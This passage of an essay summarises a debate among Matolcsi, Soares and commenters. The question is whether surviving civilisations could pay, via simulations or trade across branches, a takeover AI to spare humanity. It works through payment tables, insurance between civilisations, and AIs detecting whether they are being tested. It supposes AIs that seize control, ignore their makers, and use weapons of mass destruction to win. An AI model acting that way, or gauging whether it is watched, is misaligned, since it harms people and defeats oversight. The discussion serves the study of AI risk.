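Simulations could also work against humans. An AI that had already won could simulate young AIs itself and reward those that ignored their makers. If it had been almost certain to win, it would control far more resources than the survivors and could run more simulations. Matolcsi replies that running simulations takes few resources and that the rewards are what matter. Some humans would give up many planets to save the Earth, but an AI that valued every planet equally would have no reason to offer more than they would for a single planet.

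Soares suggested that an AI might care about how its copies fared, however many there were. Such an AI might see the simulations as a threat and refuse to give in, since it would be better off if nobody had created copies to put pressure on it. Matolcsi tries to avoid this by making sure that every simulated AI, even one that doesn't cooperate, is glad to have existed.

### How rare the survivors could be

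Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of AI may be unsure how hard the problem is, rather than believing that humans keep control in 20 per cent of branches. The problem may be so easy that nearly every branch succeeds, or so hard that nearly every branch fails. Soares suspects that the outcome is already largely settled in this way. If humanity needed 75 more even-odds quantum events to go its way, it would survive in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². That is roughly the number of stars within reach, so even if the survivors gave away everything, they could offer only about one star for each lost branch.

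The table shows how much each surviving civilisation would have to give up to compensate all the AIs that had taken over elsewhere. It assumes that these AIs value every star equally, and it includes nothing extra to make the deal attractive.

| Share of civilisations that survive | Payment if sparing humans uses up one star | Payment if it causes a loss of one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
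| 1 in 2 | 1 part in 4 × 10²² | 1 part in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 part in 4 × 10¹³ | ten times everything they own |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | everything they own | impossible |

The deal therefore depends heavily on how much an AI would lose by delaying its expansion. One commenter guessed that evolved life controls 1 per cent of the multiverse and would use a millionth of its resources to save others. That comes to one part in 100 million of the total, which would only just offset a year's delay if aliens were close, but would offset the loss of a single star many times over.

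In reply to Soares, Matolcsi and this commenter argued that survivors can't be as rare as one in 2⁷⁵ if work on AI safety is worth doing. Suppose a researcher's twenty-year career lowers the risk of losing control by one in 10 billion. Ten lucky quantum events might spare the researcher an illness and so add a week of work, which would lower the risk by about one in 10 trillion. About one branch in a thousand would have that luck, and this alone would make survivors millions of times more common than one in 2⁷⁵.

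Soares answered that his work matters only if the outcome isn't already settled against humanity, and that he was considering the case where it is. He agreed that 75 events would very probably be enough if they had begun fifty years ago, because they could change who was born. But survivors who branched off that early would have many more lost civilisations to save, and less reason to care about ours.

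### Whether payers must know whom they are saving

Soares also argued that distant survivors would struggle to tell which civilisations had really existed and failed. He compared this to working out how the particles of a gas are arranged after it was squeezed into the corner of a box and then spread out. Anyone can describe a plausible arrangement, but almost none of these would return to the corner if time ran backwards, so almost none could be the real one. Similarly, survivors could easily imagine a plausible lost civilisation, but it would probably never have existed.

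Each bit of information they lack halves the amount they can direct to a particular civilisation. If they lack 50 bits, only about one part in 10¹⁵ of the total goes to any one real civilisation. If only one civilisation in a billion survives, that adds the equivalent of another 30 bits. The resulting 80 bits exceeds the 75 at which they can no longer offer a star. Soares thought the shortfall might easily be 1,000 bits, which would reduce their offer to practically nothing.

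Matolcsi replied that survivors don't have to single out a particular kind of AI. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally common kinds, half of all branches contain survivors, and each group of survivors gives ten planets to one kind chosen at random. AIs that want obelisks receive planets in only one surviving branch in 2¹⁰⁰, but they also control only one lost branch in 2¹⁰⁰, and they give up one planet in each. They still gain ten planets for every one they give up, because the number of kinds reduces gains and losses by the same factor.

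The survivors likewise don't need to describe the people they want to save. They can use the short rule "we reward AIs that spare their makers", because each AI already knows who its makers are.

Matolcsi proposed settling the disagreement with a bet, and while they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that his argument about missing information was wrong. Instead of inventing a realistic civilisation, survivors could wait until an alien species within their territory was about to launch a dangerous AI, and test that AI. As long as AIs couldn't find any difference in values between the AIs that survivors tested and the ones that really took over, they would all expect to gain from the deal.

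One commenter still objected that an ideal reasoner would know exactly which environments occur in simulations and would almost always find that its own environment was not one of them. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence might be very hard, but thought this no longer mattered much if the survivors could use real aliens.

### Insurance between civilisations

The concession removes the need to identify humanity, but someone must still be willing to give up resources to protect a broad class of species. One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that civilisations could insure one another. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control of AI, and each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. If the planets that keep control trade resources for the survival of those that lose it, everyone dies only if all three lose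 control, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50 per cent to 87.5 per cent.

Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who wants to join an insurance scheme with healthy people. A civilisation that handles AI competently might work out that it was never in much danger, and so see no reason to share the risk of one that was. The commenter replied that such a civilisation would have wanted the insurance before it worked this out. The same disagreement arises in the counterfactual mugging and in Dai's example about a digit of pi. Soares doubts that competent civilisations would accept an agreement that looked good only if they didn't think too hard about it.

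The failures may also be linked. If controlling a superintelligence is too hard for species like humans, all three planets will fail and the deal will protect none of them. The commenter thought that even in bad cases, more than one in a thousand similar civilisations would probably succeed. That rate would be enough, according to the table above.

### Which patron to please

An AI willing to please distant trading partners still has to work out what they want. They might care about humans, octopuses or even rocks. One commenter imagined that relatives of crocodiles in the Triassic had a 20 per cent chance of eventually producing an AI that shared their values, while humans had a 0.01 per cent chance. The crocodiles' descendants would then have 2,000 times as many branches to trade from. Matolcsi doubts that such distant civilisations would care much about what happens to humans, whereas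 human survivors would remember being afraid for their own families. The crocodiles' descendants might therefore trade with the AI for other things and offer nothing for the Earth.

Another reply is that participants could begin with a small group that all its members would recognise as a Schelling point. The group might consist of the winners, human or machine, of the race to build advanced AI in all the branches that have split off since the race began. They would have similar histories and could predict one another fairly well. Once they had a deal, they could negotiate as a group with winners from branches that split off earlier, and later with stranger minds. Each round would be harder, because there would be more possible starting points and the other side's values would be harder to guess.

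This order favors humans, who would be among the most prominent members of the first group. An AI with more to gain from the crocodiles' descendants might think a different group was the obvious place to start.

### What being spared would mean

Even if the deal worked, it might not protect people during the takeover itself. Matolcsi's terms reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed, so an AI that killed a billion out of eight billion would lose 1.25 of its ten planets. But if 10²² stars are within reach, raising its chance of winning them by one part in 10¹⁸ is worth 10,000 stars to it. Matolcsi accepts that it might therefore use weapons of mass destruction if they made victory more likely. At that stage, the AI might also reason too poorly to predict what distant survivors would reward.

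Humans could "survive" the takeover in several ways. Matolcsi would give the full ten planets if humans could live freely on Earth, and two if the AI left only a small population or ran copies of people's minds on computers. The AI might also kill everyone, store scans of their brains and sell them. Soares thinks the whole scheme is better understood as this kind of sale. If aliens with resources arrived, they could buy a lost species from its AI without deceiving anyone. Some would treat the humans kindly, and some might honour an insurance agreement, but others would want them for their own purposes. He would describe this outcome as the AI killing everyone, with a chance that aliens later buy copies.

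Survivors who regard a copy as the same person may not need to trade with an AI. They could simulate many possible worlds, find people who are about to die, and let them go on living in the survivors' own region. Only those who want humans to survive in their original world have a reason to trade with a paperclip maximiser for the Earth.

Some AIs would also want things that the survivors couldn't acceptably give them. If an AI wanted to create suffering, the survivors couldn't give it ten planets to use as it liked. Matolcsi would look for a substitute that the AI valued as much, but thinks there might not always be one.

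In the best case, humans would keep one planet and the paperclip maximiser would take nearly everything else within reach. Humans could have had all of it with an AI that shared their values. The trade also offers no protection if every attempt to build such an AI fails, because it relies on the resources of civilisations that succeed. The less often civilisations succeed, the less they can do for those that fail.
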